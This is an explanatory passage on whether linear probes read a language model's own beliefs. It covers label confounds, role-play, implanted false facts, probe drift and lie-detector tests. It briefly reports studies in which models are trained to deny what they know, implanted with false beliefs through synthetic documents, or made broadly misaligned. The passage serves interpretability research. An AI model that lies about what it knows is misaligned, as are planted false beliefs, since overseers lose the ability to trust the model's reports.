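Adding popular myths to the probe's training data, labeled "false", would help rule out the possibility that the probe reads "widely believed". But the model may have absorbed a myth from its own training text. A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly would then get that example wrong, and training would push the probe away from belief. To avoid this, a researcher would have to know beforehand which myths the model believes. Claims like the one about the baker have the opposite problem, because the model has probably never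 come across the answer.

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by inventing facts, such as that Carol lives in Italy, and stating them in a passage. The model can get these facts from the passage, but nobody believes them and no website confirms them, so a probe that works on them can't be detecting how popular a claim is. It might still be detecting only what the passage asserts.

A model might represent what it estimates most people believe, and this representation could come close to meeting all four criteria without being the model's own belief. It would be accurate on settled claims, fairly coherent and available for every subject. Using it would also help the model predict text, because people write what they believe, whether or not it is true. The two would differ only on claims where the model takes most people to be wrong.

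Methods that use no labels do not escape the problem. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many things besides belief are coherent, and they cite a similar argument that Farquhar and colleagues made in 2023. A short calculation makes it exact for contrast-consistent search, whose loss depends only on the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. Take any feature h that is either 1 or 0 for each question, and suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

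(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² = (h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The loss is as low as it can be, whatever h is. If every prompt mentions the opinion of someone called Alice, h could be 1 whenever Alice would answer "Yes", and the probe would then read Alice's opinions instead of the model's. The activations must contain this feature in a form that a linear probe can use, which rules out most arbitrary choices of h but not the opinions of people in the text, because a model needs to keep track of those anyway.

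### Wrong about the person, right about the model

In their dashboard study, Chen and colleagues saw several cases like that of the man who was offered dresses. In each, the probe's reading was wrong about the participant but matched how the chatbot behaved.

Scoring probes against facts can therefore favor the wrong probe. Suppose a model is right about the gender of 70% of its users. One probe matches the model's assumption 95% of the time. Another predicts gender from the user's words, regardless of the model's assumption, and is right about 80% of users. If all their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

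| | Matches the user | Matches the model's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the assumption | 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% | 95% |
| Probe that interprets the words | 80% | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% |

A researcher who had only the users' real genders would choose the second probe, even though it is much worse at the dashboard's task. The labels in a synthetic dataset lead to the same mistake, because they record what the generator was told about the user, not what the probed model assumed.

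Users whom the model misreads are the most useful cases for telling the two probes apart, because the facts and the model's assumption then predict different behavior. In the dress example, though, a probe might detect the word "dress" in the chatbot's earlier recommendation instead of an assumption about the user. A cleaner test would record the probe's reading before the chatbot's first recommendation, then check whether that reading predicts the recommendation better than the user's real gender does. The test should also include a classifier that sees only the text, since the user's words may be enough to predict both the reading and the recommendation.

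The other criteria suggest further tests. A user can't be both a child and an older adult, so high scores for both would be incoherent. "I'm fifteen" and "I turn sixteen next year" should give nearly the same reading. If the model has one representation of age, the same direction should work whether the user wants help with homework or a recipe.

### What the model believes and what a character believes

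Suppose that in a story, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. A model that understands the story has to represent both colors, so finding "blue" in its activations with a probe does not show that the model believes the cup is blue.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes that read single attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct and estimate how likely a claim is from one character's point of view. The results suggest that a model can distinguish different points of view, but they don't indicate where it stores the difference.

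*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot in Language Models* argues that models store a value such as "blue" in the same way whether a character believes it or it is actually true. When a question arrives, a separate mechanism, which the paper calls a router, selects the belief or the reality. In three models, moving the part of the activations that held a believed value into a question about reality, or the reverse, shifted the answer 87% to 95% of the way to the swapped-in value. Swapping the parts that acted as routers for belief and for reality had a much smaller effect, at most 16%.

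If this is right, a probe on the stored value could be perfectly accurate about what a text mentions but fail to identify whose view it is. The propositional probes of Feng and colleagues, which read facts such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy), would also need to be tested on passages where someone merely thinks Carol lives in Italy.

### Models that play a role

Role-play raises the same problem for the model's own statements. When a model playing Aristotle asserts that the Sun orbits the Earth, its belief may have changed, or it may be representing what Aristotle would say. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied this with ten historical figures and five general character types from various eras.

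For each character, Claude wrote false claims that the character would have believed and false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through a substance called the ether. Both kinds of claims are false, so a probe for truth alone should give them the same score, and any difference should reflect the character.

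They gave Llama-3.3-70B a character in several ways, from a simple prompt to two forms of training. Ordinary fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in character. Open Character Training also taught the model a short description of the character's worldview and had it describe itself as that character. For comparison, they trained models on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, to make them behave badly in many other areas. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

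They scored claims with truth probes, on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. They also tested the model's behavior. In one test, they put a false claim into the model's reply and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
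|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models trained on answers in character therefore spoke like the character but showed little sign of sharing his beliefs. They defended 65% of the true claims that the character would have accepted, so they were not giving in to every challenge. They often stayed in character when they withdrew a false claim.

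The other two methods rank differently by probe score than by behavior. Models defended false claims slightly more often after Open Character Training than after emergent misalignment, although their probe scores rose less than half as much. But in the last row, the 0.28 rise in probe score is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while the behavioral figures cover 13 categories, some of them neutral. The 0.12 figure is also uncertain, because Sturgeon and colleagues elsewhere report the same value as a difference between the two kinds of false claim at layer 30. At layer 56, where their probes were more reliable on chat-formatted text, that difference was 0.20.

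Role-play had some effect on the probe scores. For all 15 characters, a prompt alone raised the scores of claims the character would have believed relative to claims he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that the probe was not just detecting what the character would say, because a direction that separates the two kinds of claim is almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is weak support, since two perpendicular directions can still give similar scores, as Ying and colleagues' weighted similarity shows.

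These results seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a truth direction reversed during some conversations. But they used other models and much longer conversations, and the direction reversed mainly on questions about the conversation's topic. Perhaps a short instruction to be Darwin does not change how a model represents the facts, but many turns of talk about chakras change what it treats as true for the rest of that conversation.

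### Models trained on false facts

Implanting a false fact in a model separates belief from truth more directly. A researcher trains the model on the falsehood until the model seems to accept it, then applies a truth probe. If the probe reads beliefs, it should classify the falsehood as true.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false fact, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world in which the fact is true, and the researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on these documents and ordinary web pages. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers also tried editing the model's weights directly and stating the fact in a prompt, for which they used the best of 20 versions.

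They trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims and the correct versions. After the model had been trained on the documents, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false, except for the most absurd claims. This is good evidence against some other explanations of what the probe detects. No website confirms the implanted claim that cakes need 450°F, and most bakers would deny it, so the probe was not detecting what is easy to verify or widely believed in the real world. It could still have been detecting what the model takes to be widely believed, because the documents would have changed that too.

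The probe gave much the same result when the falsehood was only in the prompt. But the prompted models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it or when they were told to answer from first principles, while most of the models trained on documents did not. The probe therefore can't distinguish a lasting belief from one the model adopts for a single conversation, or perhaps from a representation of the claim in the prompt.

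In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, then trained probes on these and 20 ordinary facts, each time leaving out the fact being tested.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No, in all cases |
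| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | No, in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A probe that can detect an implanted falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one of the probes relied partly on features that track how normal a text seems. Slocum and colleagues included implanted true facts so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing synthetic material. But documents about false facts may differ from documents about true ones, because strange facts need more explanation.

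The same uncertainty affects tests of lie detectors. Researchers often train a model to deny something it supposedly knows, then check whether a probe detects the lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) presents evidence that such models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If training has changed the belief as well as the answer, the model is not lying, and researchers will mark the probe wrong for correctly finding no lie.

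### When training moves the direction

Further training can also change how a model represents truth, which makes an old probe less reliable. Suppose each activation has two numbers, with true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and a probe has the weights (1, 0). Training then moves the true statements to (0.6, 0.8) and the false ones to (−0.6, −0.8). The two groups are as far apart as before, but the gap between the old probe's scores for them shrinks from 2 to 1.2. Its AUROC is still perfect, because every true statement scores above every false one.

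Sturgeon and colleagues found changes of about this size. The cosine similarity between truth directions before and after training was about 0.58 for emergent misalignment and averaged 0.40 for Open Character Training. They therefore fitted a new probe to each trained model and rescaled its scores. For emergent misalignment, the rise was at least as large with the original probe as with the new ones. For Open Character Training, only the new probes showed lower scores for modern truths that the character's era rejected. The models' behavior supports the new probes here, because the models with Open Character Training denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

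Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, kept the original probe and measured how much it had deteriorated. They studied a side effect of document training, in which a model trained to believe in one invented company also starts to treat unrelated fictions as real. Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before this training and 55% after. To counter the effect, they used a method called grafting, in which they trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting change in weights to the chat model.

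To check the probe, they applied it to ordinary true and false statements in each trained model. In chat format without a system prompt, its AUROC on Qwen3-14B was 0.98 before training, 0.95 after grafting and 0.90 after direct training. The probe still worked, but it had deteriorated most in the models that seemed most damaged, so part of the apparent damage may be measurement error. The check may also overstate the probe's accuracy, because its perfect score on the original model without chat format suggests that it was trained on these same statements.

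The results for Llama-3.3-70B resemble the made-up case. Direct training reduced the gap between the probe's average scores for real and invented things from 28.6 to 11.1 points, but the AUROC for real against fictional things fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. The gap and the AUROC may not cover exactly the same items, but a smaller gap with nearly the same ranking suggests that the model could still tell most real things from invented ones, and that the scale of the scores had changed more than the model's beliefs.

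### When the probe and the answer disagree

Nutter and colleagues also asked the models directly, with questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?", and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The table gives the average probability that something is real, according to Qwen3-14B's answers and according to the probe.

| | Real things, answer | Invented things, answer | Real things, probe | Invented things, probe |
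|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91% | 6% | 76% | 45% |
| Grafting | 91% | 23% | 67% | 48% |
| Direct training | 92% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Both the model's answers and the probe show that direct training did more damage than grafting, but they show different kinds of damage. In its answers, the model came to accept invented things as real and stayed confident about real things, whereas the probe mainly showed a loss of confidence in real things. The answers therefore support a statement such as "the model now believes that invented companies exist" much more than the probe does.

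*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) studied how 12 language models represent their own and other people's beliefs. Probes sometimes recovered what a character believed when the model answered a question about it incorrectly, and targeted changes to the activations could correct the answer. This suggests that the information was in the model but had too little influence on its answer. However, the representations were sensitive to how the prompt was worded, so they do poorly on coherence.

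In other cases there may be no single belief to find. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false physics used the inverse cube law to solve problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. Either answer would look like a belief to a researcher who saw only that one. A person who behaved like this might be confused or have changed their mind, but the model starts every conversation from the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs would have to be within a conversation.

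A probe's disagreement with the model's answer is thus weak evidence, on its own, that the model is lying. The model may be speaking for a character or failing to use what it has computed, or the probe may be reading something other than a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile without a basis in behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behavior alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, but their criterion of use also requires that a belief affect what the model does.

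Sturgeon and colleagues measured how closely probe scores match models' behavior on individual claims. Models playing a character defended a claim about 7% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was 0.21, so probe scores explained only about 4% of the variation in whether a model defended a claim.
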